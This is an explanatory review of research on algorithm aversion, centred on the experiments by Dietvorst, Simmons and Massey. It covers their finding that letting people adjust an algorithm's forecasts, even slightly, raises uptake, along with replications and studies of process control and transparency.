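# Overcoming algorithm aversion by letting people modify algorithmic forecasts

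## What is algorithm aversion, and why might letting people change a forecast reduce it?

People choose an imperfect forecasting algorithm far more often when they can change its forecasts, even if only slightly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reported this from three experiments. The paper is usually dated 2018, when it appeared in print in *Management Science*.

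Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to use an algorithm they know to be imperfect, even when it forecasts better than the available human. In this literature, an "algorithm" is any fixed, evidence-based procedure that turns data into a forecast. It can be a machine-learning model or a formula simple enough to work out by hand, such as one that multiplies a student's test score and grades by fixed weights and adds the results.

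Simple formulas have a long record of predicting better than people. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) traces this record back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed 20 studies on matters such as academic performance and parole violations and found that algorithms did better than people. Robyn Dawes later gathered evidence that simple linear models beat experts at clinical diagnosis and at predicting graduate students' success. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Algorithms did 10% better on average, and they beat people far more often than people beat them. This advantage is modest but appears across many fields, yet many professionals still don't use algorithms. In a 2009 survey of 183 clinical psychologists, only 31% used them when making clinical predictions.

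Before 2015, scholars had explained algorithm aversion mostly from anecdote, suggesting that people want perfect forecasts, think algorithms cannot learn, or find it dehumanising to reduce a person to a formula. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey proposed a hypothesis that was easier to test, that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after the same mistake. In their example, a driver leaves the usual route on a hunch and arrives 20 minutes late. Most drivers would dismiss the mistake, but if a satnav had suggested the same detour, many would stop trusting it.

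### The 2015 experiments

The 361 participants in Study 1 acted as business school admissions officers in a university laboratory. They saw eight facts about each real past applicant, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and forecast the applicant's percentile rank among classmates. The rank was based on a measure of success that combined grades, classmates' respect, the prestige of the first employer and progress at work two years later. A statistical model forecast the same percentiles from the same facts.

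The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups, which differed only in what happened before the main task. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answer after each. A second watched the model make 15 forecasts and also saw the right answers. A third did both at once, and a control group had no practice. In the main task, everyone had to choose either their own forecasts or the model's for all ten paid rounds, earning $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the right answer. Participants could not average the two or overrule the model when it looked wrong.

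Study 3b put the same choice to 1,036 people online, with a different task: ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers. Here participants staked a single forecast. Two tutorials that rerun the analysis from the original data, *An example data analysis* for Study 1 and *Reproducing the original findings* for Study 3b, give the counts behind these shares:

| What participants saw before choosing | Study 1: chose the model | Study 3b: chose the model |
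|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 65% | 54% |
| Their own forecasts | 63% | 60% |
| The model's forecasts | 26% | 44% |
| Both | 23% | 42% |

Most people in the control groups chose the algorithm, so the aversion in these studies appears once people have seen the algorithm make mistakes and is not a general dislike of machines. Seeing their own mistakes had no comparable effect, although those mistakes were larger. Among people who saw both forecasters in Study 1, the algorithm missed by 23 percentiles on average and the humans by 27. The gap was much wider in Study 3b, where the algorithm missed by 4.4 ranks and the humans by 8.3.

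Bad luck in practice can't explain the result either. Across the five studies, 610 of the 741 people who saw both forecasters saw the model do better. When Dietvorst and colleagues looked only at those people, uptake (the share who choose the algorithm when they may refuse it) in Studies 1, 3b and 4 was still clearly lower than among people who had never seen the model perform. In Study 3a, a smaller run of the airline task, the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.11).

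Seeing the model perform reduced its uptake by about 40 percentage points in Study 1 but by about 14 in Study 3b. The smaller figure is probably the safer estimate. Study 3b was the largest of the five studies, and the researchers ran it as a direct repeat of Study 3a because some of their similar earlier studies had given weaker results.

In all four studies that varied experience, confidence in the model fell after people saw it perform, while confidence in the human fell reliably in only one. This fits the hypothesis, but in Study 3b practice also changed how people judged their own forecasting. The control group expected to get 16.7 of the 50 states exactly right and people who had practised expected 8.4, when the true figure was about 2. Although practice halved this estimate, it did not reliably push people towards the model. Among people equally confident in both forecasters, most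 chose the human.

Direct replications are scarce. *Replication report resources*, a set of course notes on repeating the 2015 work, lists only one published replication of Study 3b, by Jung and Seiter in 2021, which found an effect of similar size. In that replication, 67% of people with no feedback chose the algorithm, compared with 47% of those who had seen both forecasters perform. *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, a less direct test by Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, followed people through successive forecasts of a time series and did not confirm the aversion. With 87 participants, it is only weak evidence against studies with samples in the hundreds.

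### How general is the aversion?

Many later writers cite the 2015 paper as showing that people distrust algorithms in general, which it does not claim. Definitions of algorithm aversion have also changed. *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion* collects several, including one that defines it as discounting a computer's advice more heavily than identical advice from a person. That is a separate hypothesis, which does not depend on people seeing the algorithm make mistakes, and the evidence for it is mixed at best. Prahl and Van Swol, in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, did not find that people generally use human advice more than automated advice.

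In 2019, *Algorithm appreciation*, by Logg, Minson and Moore, reported the opposite pattern. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. Half the participants read that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. The experiment measured "weight on advice", which is how far a person moves from the first guess towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. Someone who first guesses 143, sees 163 and settles on 153 has a weight on advice of 0.5. The average was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people. Logg and colleagues named this algorithm appreciation, and found it again when people predicted romantic attraction and the popularity of songs. They also asked researchers to predict the romantic-attraction result, and the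 researchers expected aversion.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Participants in the 2019 experiments had no feedback on the algorithm's accuracy, like the 2015 control groups, who also mostly chose the algorithm. The photograph experiment compared the algorithm with other people's advice, whereas most of the 2015 studies compared it with the participant's own judgment, which people tend to overrate whoever the competing adviser is. To test this, Logg and colleagues used the airline task without feedback and found that 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, while 66% chose it over their own. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore attachment to one's own opinion. This does not explain all of it, because in Study 4 of the 2015 paper people chose between the model and a stranger, and seeing the model perform still made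 them less likely to choose it.

Algorithm aversion also depends on the task. Qin and colleagues, in *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), pooled 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They sorted decisions by whether people see AI as more capable than humans and whether people think the decision needs tailoring to the individual. People lean towards AI when it seems more capable and tailoring seems unnecessary (average d = 0.27), and towards humans in all other cases (d = −0.50). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation; 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. Airline forecasts presumably belong in the group where people lean towards AI, but a forecast of one applicant's career is harder to place.

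Study results vary widely around these averages. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives an 80% prediction interval for the favourable group, the range in which four out of five new studies should fall. With eight outliers removed, the interval runs from −0.14 to 0.67, so a new study of a task where people ought to prefer AI could easily find mild aversion.

A second meta-analysis from the same year, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covers two decades of research on consumers' responses to AI, with 440 effects and 76,142 people. The average effect is d = −0.21, a small aversion. The aversion is smaller in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years, particularly for judgments of performance and competence. Responses were more negative in transport and public safety than in business and management. The two meta-analyses differ on robots. Qin and colleagues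 found more appreciation for physical robots than for disembodied algorithms, while *Not all AI is created equal* reports the most negative responses to embodied AI. It is probably too early to put much trust in either ranking.

So a general reluctance to use algorithms is weak, and perhaps fading. In the airline task, uptake without feedback was 54% in the 2015 paper and about two-thirds in both later uses of the task, which hints at the same trend, though the samples differed. Neither overall average isolates the narrower effect, the drop in use after people see an algorithm make mistakes. Longer experience may even reverse that drop. *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information* cites work by Filiz and colleagues in which people who did similar paid tasks repeatedly, with regular feedback, came to use an algorithm more often as they learned the limits of their own ability.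 Ten or fifteen practice rounds may be too few for that to happen.

### Why the power to intervene might help

The 2015 paper ends with an acknowledgment that it offers little on how to win back people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes. This is most of the practical problem, because few outcomes worth forecasting are perfectly predictable. Even the best algorithm will sometimes be visibly wrong, so a person who refuses imperfect algorithms will refuse nearly all of them.

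In 1986, the psychologist Hillel Einhorn proposed that people see an algorithm's errors as inevitable but believe a human could get everything right. In the later study, Dietvorst and colleagues reasoned that if this inevitability puts people off, letting them step in when the algorithm looks wrong should make it more acceptable, because they no longer have to let a mistake through. The same logic should apply to any forecaster people expect to make mistakes, including a human.

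The 2015 data only partly support Einhorn's premise. In Study 3b, every group, including those who had seen the model make mistakes, rated the model as more likely than themselves to produce a perfect forecast. But participants thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, in every study that measured these beliefs. Perhaps people object to an algorithm's errors because they expect it to keep making them, whereas a person might do better next time. Letting people adjust the forecast would help in this case too, because it brings someone who can learn back into the process. However, these ratings were exploratory, and the 2015 experiments did not test this explanation directly.

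Studies going back to the early 1980s show that people who adjust an algorithm's forecasts often make them worse. Dietvorst and colleagues hoped that the benefit of getting more people to use the algorithm would outweigh this harm, especially if the adjustments were capped. If a user may move each forecast by only a few points, the final number has to stay close to the algorithm's, however poor the user's judgment. The approach works only if such limited control is enough to persuade people to use the algorithm.

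## What did the 2018 experiments find?

All three experiments in the 2018 paper used the same task. Participants read nine facts about each of a series of real high school seniors (pupils in their final year) and predicted the student's percentile on a standardised maths test. A statistical model also predicted each student's percentile. Dietvorst and colleagues told participants, truthfully, that analysts had built the model from data on thousands of seniors and that it used only the same nine facts. They also said that its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as a simple linear regression whose workings participants never saw.

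Predicting students' percentiles is hard, so an average miss of 17.5 is better than it sounds. If the percentiles run evenly from 0 to 100, someone who answers 50 every time will miss by about 25 on average.

In the laboratory, participants earned a $5 bonus if their forecasts were off by no more than 5 percentiles on average. The bonus fell by $1 for each further 5 percentiles of error, and anyone off by more than 25 percentiles earned no bonus. The online experiments used the same scale with a top bonus of $0.50.

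### Study 1: does a little control raise uptake?

Study 1 took place in a university laboratory with 288 people, whose average age was 22. In the can't-change condition, participants chose before they began whether the model's 20 forecasts, unchanged, or their own would count. Participants in the adjust-by-10 condition made the same choice, but those who chose the model could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In another condition, change-10, participants could change 10 of the model's 20 forecasts by any amount. Everyone had to type a sentence describing their condition's rule, so probably few misunderstood it.

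Only 32% of the can't-change group chose the model. In the adjust-by-10 group 76% did, and in the change-10 group 73%.

The use-freely group made no such choice. These participants saw the model's forecast next to each student's details and then entered any number they liked. Bohlen and colleagues explain that a yes-or-no decision at the start would have been meaningless, because participants could copy or ignore the model every time. This group therefore has no uptake figure, but its forecasts differed from the model's by 8.18 percentiles on average, compared with 18.66 in the can't-change group.

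The 18.66 figure measures how far people's forecasts were from the model's when they hadn't seen the model's. Everyone in the can't-change group entered forecasts this way, including those who had already chosen to let the model determine their pay, so the figure includes forecasts that had no effect on pay. Still, the contrast is large. People who see the model's number first stay fairly close to it even when nothing obliges them to. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to start from a number one has just seen and adjust too little.

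People in the adjust-by-10 group who chose the model moved its forecasts by 4.71 percentiles on average, compared with 8.18 in the use-freely group. The limit may not have caused this difference, because the use-freely group included people who would have refused the model if they could.

All three groups with some control made smaller errors and earned more than the can't-change group. The can't-change group did worse because its members used the model less often, not because they were worse at forecasting. People who went without the model were much more likely to make very large errors. In the use-freely group, no one's average error exceeded 28 percentiles.

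Dietvorst and colleagues repeated Study 1 online with 1,040 people and the airline task from 2015, and described the results in an earlier version of the paper. People were again more likely to choose the model when they could change its forecasts. In the can't-change group, 47% chose it, compared with 75% of people who could move each forecast by up to 5 ranks and 77% of people who could overrule 10 of the 20. The group that could overrule ten forecasts was no more accurate than the can't-change group. Those in it who chose the model shifted the ten changeable forecasts by 4.17 ranks on average, almost as much as the model's own average error of 4.3. The group with the 5-rank limit was slightly more accurate than the can't-change group, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.097). The use-freely group was clearly more accurate than the can't-change group.

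So more uptake does not guarantee better forecasts, and a few overrules of unlimited size can cancel the whole gain. After this result, the researchers dropped the overrule design from their main experiments and limited the size of each change instead. The use-freely group probably did well because even its sceptics had the model's forecasts on the screen, while people in the other groups who refused the model never saw them.

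The airline version can be roughly compared with the 2015 work. Its can't-change group knew the model's average error but had not watched it forecast, and 47% of them chose to use it. In 2015, 54% of the control group chose the model, as did 42% to 44% of the people who had watched it. Being told a model's average error may therefore discourage people from using it, though less than seeing the model make mistakes does. The comparison is limited because the two studies differed in pay and in how many forecasts were at stake. Neither Study 1 nor Study 2 showed people the model's mistakes before they chose, so both tested people who knew only in the abstract that the model was imperfect. This is a milder version of the problem that the 2015 paper left unsolved.

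### Study 2: how much control do people need?

If people want to be able to fix the model's mistakes, a limit of 10 percentiles should attract them much more than a limit of 2. In Study 2, Dietvorst and colleagues tested this with 816 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

| Permitted change to each forecast | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
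|---|---|---|
| None (can't-change) | 47% | n/a |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 |

Cutting the limit by 80%, to 2 percentiles, made no detectable difference to uptake (p = 0.81). Each group had only about 200 people, so the data can't rule out a gap of around ten percentage points between the widest and narrowest limits. But uptake was still far higher in the 2-percentile group than in the group that couldn't change the forecasts. A supplementary study also found that uptake was insensitive to how many forecasts people could overrule. The researchers concluded that people want "some control" over the outcome but do not particularly want more.

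This fits poorly with the project's original idea that people want to step in when an algorithm looks wrong. A change of 2 percentiles can barely improve a forecast that is off by 17, so a realistic hope of correcting the model's errors can't be what drew people in that group to it.

Participants also left much of their allowance unused, which surprised the researchers. People with a limit of 5 or 2 percentiles used all of it less often than might be expected, given that people with a 10-percentile limit moved forecasts by 5.00 percentiles on average. Perhaps people treat the limit as a hint about what size of change is sensible and scale their changes to match, but Study 2 did not test this.

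Accuracy and pay improved in all three adjustable groups. In the 10-percentile group, the forecasts that counted were more accurate than in the can't-change group (p = 0.009 for the difference in error), even though they were not reliably closer to the model's (p = 0.48). The likely explanation is that large departures from the model add disproportionately more error than small ones. The can't-change group combined people who followed the model exactly with people who ignored it and sometimes missed badly. Most people in the 10-percentile group strayed a little, which adds hardly any error when the model is itself off by 17.5.

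The researchers showed this insensitivity only for the limits they tested. They tried no limit below 2 percentiles and none between 10 and complete freedom. They note that people might use the algorithm less with a limit of 1, or more with a limit of 20.

### Study 3: does the effect survive feedback?

In Studies 1 and 2, people chose whether to use the algorithm before they had made a forecast or seen a result. Organisations also need staff to keep using an algorithm after it has been wrong, so Study 3 followed 818 people, again online, through two rounds of ten forecasts with feedback in between.

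In the first round, the researchers assigned each participant a method, and nobody could refuse the model. Half were in a model-only group, which saw the model's forecasts but could not change them. A quarter could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could use the forecasts however they liked. Everyone then rated their satisfaction with the method and their confidence in it, and learned their average error and earnings.

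For the second round, everyone then chose between using the model alone, their own forecasts alone, or one adjustable version of the model. People who had adjusted the model by up to 10 percentiles or used it freely could choose that same version again. Half of the model-only group got the 10-percentile version as their adjustable option, and the other half got free use.

People who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with their method than the model-only group. They were only slightly more confident that it had performed well, and that difference could be due to chance. They were about as satisfied with a 10-percentile limit on adjustments as with complete freedom.

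In the earlier version of the paper, Dietvorst and colleagues also reported that control makes people more tolerant of errors. Their evidence was that only the model-only group became significantly less satisfied and less confident after learning its results. The published paper omits this claim. That seems right, because participants had also read about two other methods before giving their second ratings, so a drop in satisfaction might reflect either the feedback or a comparison with more attractive options. The "tolerance" finding therefore deserves less weight when it appears in accounts of the earlier version.

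In the second round, more than 80% of people in every group chose to use the model in some form. Of those who had adjusted its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 53% chose to do so again, and 51% of those who had used the model freely chose to keep doing so. People with limited control were therefore no more likely to abandon their method than people with unlimited control.

Every second-round menu in Study 3 included an adjustable option, so no group faced the old all-or-nothing decision after feedback. The study therefore can't show how many people would have dropped the model without that option, or that adjustability cures the aversion, even though the 80% uptake was much higher than uptake after feedback in 2015. The feedback was also gentler than in 2015, when people saw the answer to each case. In Study 3, they got one average for ten forecasts and never saw the model miss a particular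 student by 40 percentiles.

Experience with adjusting also appeared to make people more willing to leave the model alone. In the second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust chose the unmodified model, compared with 12% of the model-only group. Those who had been able to adjust also had more confidence in the model relative to themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that satisfaction with the method may influence people's opinion of the model. But the model-only group had made no forecasts of its own in the first round and so had no feedback on its own ability, which the researchers acknowledge may have contributed to its preference for its own judgment. Trying a hard task ten times could increase people's respect for a model whether or not they feel in control. Study 3 did not include the group needed to separate these explanations, one that made its own forecasts alongside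 a model it could not change.

### What did the adjustments do to accuracy?

The first round of Study 3 is the fairest test of how adjustments affect forecasts, because the researchers assigned the methods and nobody could opt out. The model-only group did best, and the use-freely group made significantly larger errors (p = 0.021). The adjust-by-10 group fell in between and did not differ reliably from either. Bonuses were small, averaging 18 cents in the use-freely group and 19 cents in the other two.

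In the second round the differences were larger:

| Method chosen for the second round | Average absolute error | Average distance from the model's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Model, adjustable by up to 10 | 17.90 | 5.04 |
| Model alone | 18.20 | 0 |
| Model, used freely | 20.25 | 7.67 |
| Own forecasts alone | 24.50 | 14.72 |

People who relied on their own forecasts missed by 24.50 percentiles on average, barely better than the roughly 25 they would have missed by if they had answered 50 for every student. Forecasts from people who could adjust the model by a limited amount were slightly more accurate than the model alone, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.33), so it isn't evidence that people improved the model's forecasts.

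These averages compare people who picked their own methods, and people who pick free use may differ from people who accept a limit. A better comparison is between the menus people were offered. Everyone in the model-only group had the same first round, and the two halves differed only in whether the adjustable option on their menu had a limit. The half offered the 10-percentile option made smaller errors in the second round than the half offered free use (p = 0.007), regardless of which method each person chose. This is good evidence that a limit helps in this task, where the person knows nothing the model doesn't. Dietvorst and colleagues expect a tight limit to do less well where forecasters have important information that the algorithm lacks.

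### Is the effect specific to algorithms?

Study S5, one of the paper's supplementary experiments, suggests that the effect extends beyond algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues offered 2,014 people the forecasts of either an algorithm or a previous participant with no special expertise. They described both as off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Half of the participants had to use the forecasts unchanged or not at all, and half could adjust them by up to 5 percentiles.

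Letting participants adjust the forecasts raised uptake of the algorithm from 46% to 69%, and uptake of the other person's forecasts from 21% to 41%. In both cases, the odds of accepting the outside forecasts rose by a factor of about 2.6. The researchers argue that participants expected both sources to make mistakes, and that people will commit more readily to any imperfect source if they can alter its forecasts.

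Adjustability gets more people to use an algorithm, but it doesn't seem to work by removing a particular distaste for algorithms, since participants in Study S5 had none to begin with. When the algorithm and the person had the same stated error, participants chose the algorithm about twice as often as the person if they could change nothing, and they still preferred it by a wide margin if they could adjust. They resisted giving up their own judgment altogether, as in the experiments by Logg and colleagues.

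### The researchers' advice to managers

Dietvorst and colleagues advise managers to ask people to commit to an algorithm whose forecasts they can change by a limited amount, instead of presenting its use as an all-or-nothing decision. People who know that an algorithm is imperfect are unlikely to commit to it completely, and staff who have to use it unaltered may become dissatisfied or push for a change. Where a limit isn't practical, the researchers recommend showing people the forecast and letting them change it as they like, since participants who could do this also did better than those in the can't-change condition in Study 1.

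The case for this advice depends on people being able to refuse to use the model. The first round of Study 3 suggests that the unaltered model is at least as accurate as people's adjusted forecasts. If a manager can impose the model and staff will comply, the case for allowing adjustments therefore rests on morale and on whether the policy will last. The experiments measured satisfaction over a few minutes of an online task, which is weak evidence about either.

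In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'*, Massey predicted "a revolt" if an organisation tells staff to take a model or leave it. He described graduate schools that received a model's ranking of applicants as advice and were free to reorder it. They were sceptical at first but eventually used the ranking almost unchanged. Simmons said that people will not use algorithms 100% of the time, but that giving them a little control can get them to 99%. That figure is roughly right for people who accept a model they can adjust only slightly, because their forecasts stay very close to it, but it leaves out the 32% in Study 2 who refused the model even when they could adjust it by 2 percentiles.

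Simmons also applied the idea to self-driving cars, predicting that people would be more willing to ride in one with an override, even an awkward one that almost nobody needed. None of the experiments tested this kind of override, and none involved professionals forecasting in their own field. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the researchers were talking to organisations about running such tests on employees and customers.

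## Does the finding replicate, and what kind of control produces it?

Other researchers have repeated the 2018 experiment with new tasks. In the two replications with full published figures, many more people chose the algorithm when they could change its forecasts. Results are less consistent for other kinds of control, such as a say in how the algorithm works, and some smaller or less fully reported studies found no benefit from control.

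### Replications with new tasks

Bohlen and colleagues asked 280 people from the online research platform Prolific to predict how many bikes a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour. Participants saw six facts, including temperature, weather and time of day, and learned that demand ranged from 0 to 1,000 bikes with an average of 190. They also learned that a machine-learning model using the same facts was off by 80 bikes on average. They made 20 predictions and could earn a bonus of up to £5. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

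In the can't-change condition, 47 of 92 people (51.1%) chose the model. Among those who could move each prediction by up to 50 bikes, 65 of 88 (73.9%) chose it, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain (p = 0.003). The other 100 participants could use the model freely, so they made no choice. The 23-percentage-point gap is close to that in the 2018 paper's online Study 2 and about half that in its laboratory Study 1.

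Predictions were also more accurate when people could change the model's forecasts. The average error was 128 bikes in the can't-change group, 110 in the group with the 50-bike limit and 100 in the use-freely group. The last two groups did not differ reliably, and both did worse than the model would have done alone.

Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, found a similar effect in a German university laboratory. Their 157 students forecast the price of an invented share over ten rounds. The price averaged €100 and depended on chance and on four factors that the students could see. A "forecasting computer" made the best possible use of the four factors, and students learned that it had come within €15 of the actual price in seven out of ten past cases. When students had no influence over the computer's forecasts, 44.2% chose to use it. When they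 could change each forecast by up to €5, 69.2% did (p = 0.010). These students changed the forecasts by only €2.11 on average, leaving more than half of their allowance unused, much as participants did in the 2018 study.

Both replications let people adjust the forecasts by a useful amount. The 50-bike limit was more than half of the bike model's average error. In the share-price task, pay rose with every €5 of accuracy, so moving a forecast €5 in the right direction would usually have earned the student another 30 cents. Neither study therefore retested the most surprising result of 2018, that people respond just as well when the limit is only 2 percentiles, about a ninth of the 2018 model's average error. As in the first two 2018 studies, participants also chose whether to use the algorithm before seeing it make a mistake.

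### Control over how the algorithm is built

Outcome control is the power to change an algorithm's forecasts, while process control is the power to influence how the algorithm is built, for example by choosing its inputs or the method that turns past data into a model. If process control reduced algorithm aversion equally well, it would have a practical advantage, because people who help set up an algorithm and then leave it alone can't make its individual forecasts worse.

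Gubaydullina and colleagues tested this with a third group of students, who could not change the forecasts but could decide how heavily the computer weighed one of the four factors, the mood of the market. They picked one of four settings once, before the forecasting began. In this group 58.5% chose the computer, which was not significantly more than the 44.2% in the group with no influence (p = 0.144).

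The data are too thin to support the researchers' conclusion that people want the final say over the result and that a general influence on the process is not enough. Uptake with input control fell a little over halfway between the other two groups, each of which had only about 50 people. The paper does not compare input control with output control directly, and based on its figures, the difference between them could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.25). The researchers also acknowledge that they had told students that market mood mattered less than the other three factors, so some students may have decided that control over it was hardly worth having.

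The 2021 replication of the airline study, with 1,840 people in eight groups, gives better evidence about control over inputs. One group learned that the algorithm could use only four of the five facts about each state, and picked which four. After ten practice rounds with feedback, about as many of them chose the algorithm as in the group that couldn't pick the facts. Unlike the German students, these participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes. However, they may have thought less of an algorithm that had to ignore one of the five facts, which would have hidden any benefit of letting them pick.

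Cheng and Chouldechova compared the two kinds of control in one project. They presented early results at a workshop in *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) and published the fuller paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, in 2023. They repeated an earlier outcome-control experiment and added process-control conditions, using participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. People were more willing to use the model if they could choose the algorithm that trained it. Letting them change the inputs made no difference, and having both outcome and process control worked no better than having either alone.

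Their replication of outcome control only "partly" confirmed the earlier finding, and they describe problems reproducing results on the two platforms. They don't specify in the abstract the platform or the comparison in which the effect failed. The platform matters because much of the 2018 evidence came from Mechanical Turk. A failure there would cast doubt on the original samples, whereas a failure on Prolific would be odd given what Bohlen and colleagues found on that platform.

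It isn't clear why choosing the training method helps when choosing inputs does not. Perhaps people see a choice of method as a chance to reject a bad one, while dropping an input looks like throwing information away. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites earlier research that fits this guess. People who can select or tune a forecasting model tend to be more satisfied and to make fewer adjustments afterwards. They don't always find the best model, but they are often good at avoiding the worst. If that holds up, control over the method may be a better compromise than control over the forecasts, but this still needs a study that tracks people from their choice of method to the accuracy of their final forecasts.

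Gubaydullina and colleagues suggest giving people only the illusion of influence, which would leave the algorithm and its accuracy unchanged. However, *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people like a social media feed more when it has settings that secretly do nothing, and found a much smaller effect than the original research had reported. The airline replication also included a sham choice, since the practice forecasts stayed the same whichever four facts people chose, and uptake did not rise. An organisation that tried this would also have to deceive its staff, who would presumably stop trusting the algorithm if they found out.

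### Does showing how the model works do the same job?

Many researchers have proposed transparency as an alternative to control. If people reject algorithms because they can't follow the reasoning, explaining it might persuade them to accept forecasts they can't change. Bohlen and colleagues tested this in the bike experiment. They used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so a set of simple graphs can show everything it does. About half of the participants in each condition saw the graphs.

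Of those who saw them, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who did not (p = 0.72). The researchers had expected a clear increase, especially among people who couldn't adjust the predictions. With only 180 people in the comparison, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 18, so the experiment neither supports transparency nor shows that it is useless.

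The results for accuracy are also inconclusive. People who saw the graphs were off by 109 bikes on average, compared with 116 for those who didn't, and their errors were smaller in all three adjustability conditions. The difference could still be due to chance (p = 0.09), and Bohlen and colleagues calculated that they would need 1,289 participants to detect such a small effect reliably. They found no sign that the effect of adjustability on accuracy depended on whether people understood the model.

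This was also a fairly weak form of transparency. Participants saw the graphs once, before they knew they would have to choose. The graphs described the model in general, not the reasons for any particular prediction, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone studied them. Earlier results, as Bohlen and colleagues summarise them, are mixed. Yeomans and colleagues found in 2019 that people accept an algorithm more readily when they understand its reasoning, while Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found in 2021 that people were not necessarily more likely to follow a simple, interpretable model than an opaque one.

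Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025), in *Not So Averse After All*, tested whether explanations affect how much people who work in business rely on forecasts. Each participant received two ready-made forecasts, one from a person and one from either another person or an algorithm, and used them to produce a third. An explanation made people rely on a forecast slightly more, by about the same amount whether the forecast came from a person or an algorithm. Opacity seems to make people slightly less willing to rely on any advice, so it can't be much of a reason for rejecting algorithms in particular.

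### Evidence that control matters less

A University of Idaho dissertation challenges the finding most directly. In its four studies, people were given process control and outcome control over an algorithm, and the results suggest that the effects of control "may not be as robust as previously assumed". But information about the algorithm's past performance may have strongly influenced what people thought of it and whether they adopted it. The public abstract includes no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is hard to tell whether the studies found a smaller effect or had too few participants to detect one.

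Kilburn and Jackson's (2025) conference poster, *Algorithm Aversion Persists*, reported that being able to customise a decision aid had no significant effect on people's trust in it, while prior experience lowered trust. Its published record is a short abstract that gives no sample size. The poster also concerns trust rather than uptake, and Kotzian and colleagues found that trust in a forecast did not affect whether people used it. In Study 3 of the 2018 paper, control raised satisfaction but did not reliably raise confidence. Adjustability could therefore raise uptake without raising trust, in which case the poster and the 2018 paper would both be right.

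*Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) is a better-documented challenge. In three experiments with about 210 people each, participants rated how strongly they preferred an algorithm or a human expert to make a decision for them. The researchers varied the benefit each offered and whether participants kept the final right to approve or refuse the decision.

When people imagined investing part of their income, giving users of the algorithm the final say explained only 1.4% of the variation in preferences, while raising the algorithm's expected return from 3% to 21% explained 25.5%. When people invested a real £1, the final say had no detectable effect. In a hypothetical dating service, it explained 14.8% of the variation, more than the 10.1% explained by the algorithm's accuracy. People valued the final say about as much when the matchmaker was human. Like Study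 S5 of the 2018 paper, this suggests that the wish for control is not specific to machines.

These experiments weaken the idea that people have a fixed need for control that any algorithm must satisfy. They provide less evidence about adjustable forecasts, because they tested a right of refusal rather than a right to change a number, and participants chose between two outside decision-makers rather than between an algorithm and their own judgment. The gap between a 3% and a 21% return is also so large that it might have hidden a modest wish for control.

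*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 effects from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23, which is small on the scale used for Cohen's d. Interventions that modified the interaction environment, such as telling people how many others found the algorithm useful or describing the task in more objective terms, had the largest average effect, at 0.55. The abstract gives no separate estimate for letting people change forecasts. Converted to the same scale, the gains in uptake in the bike and share-price experiments are both a little over 0.5. Adjustability may therefore be one of the stronger interventions, but two successful replications are too selective a sample to establish its average effect.

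### Which explanation fits?

Of the possible reasons adjustability works, a wish to understand the model is the easiest to set aside. In the 2018 paper, people were more likely to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts, even though they knew nothing about how it worked and learned nothing more from being able to adjust them. Better explanations of the model may still be useful, particularly interactive ones that let people change an input and see how the forecast changes, which Bohlen and colleagues recommend trying.

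People may choose the algorithm because they believe they can fix its errors. This explanation has more support, since it would account for why they respond to a limit of 50 bikes or €5. But it fits poorly with the 2-percentile result and with how little of the allowed adjustment people use.

A finding from Bohlen and colleagues seems to support this explanation. In their experiment, 68 people beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions, which the researchers take as a sign that people can spot and correct its shortcomings. But about 165 participants could both see and change the predictions. Someone who changed them slightly at random would have an almost even chance of beating the model over 20 rounds, so luck alone could produce 67 winners. In any case, the explanation depends on what people expect, not on how well they do. Neither replication reports asking participants,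 before they chose, how much they thought their changes would help, though this question would be easy to add.

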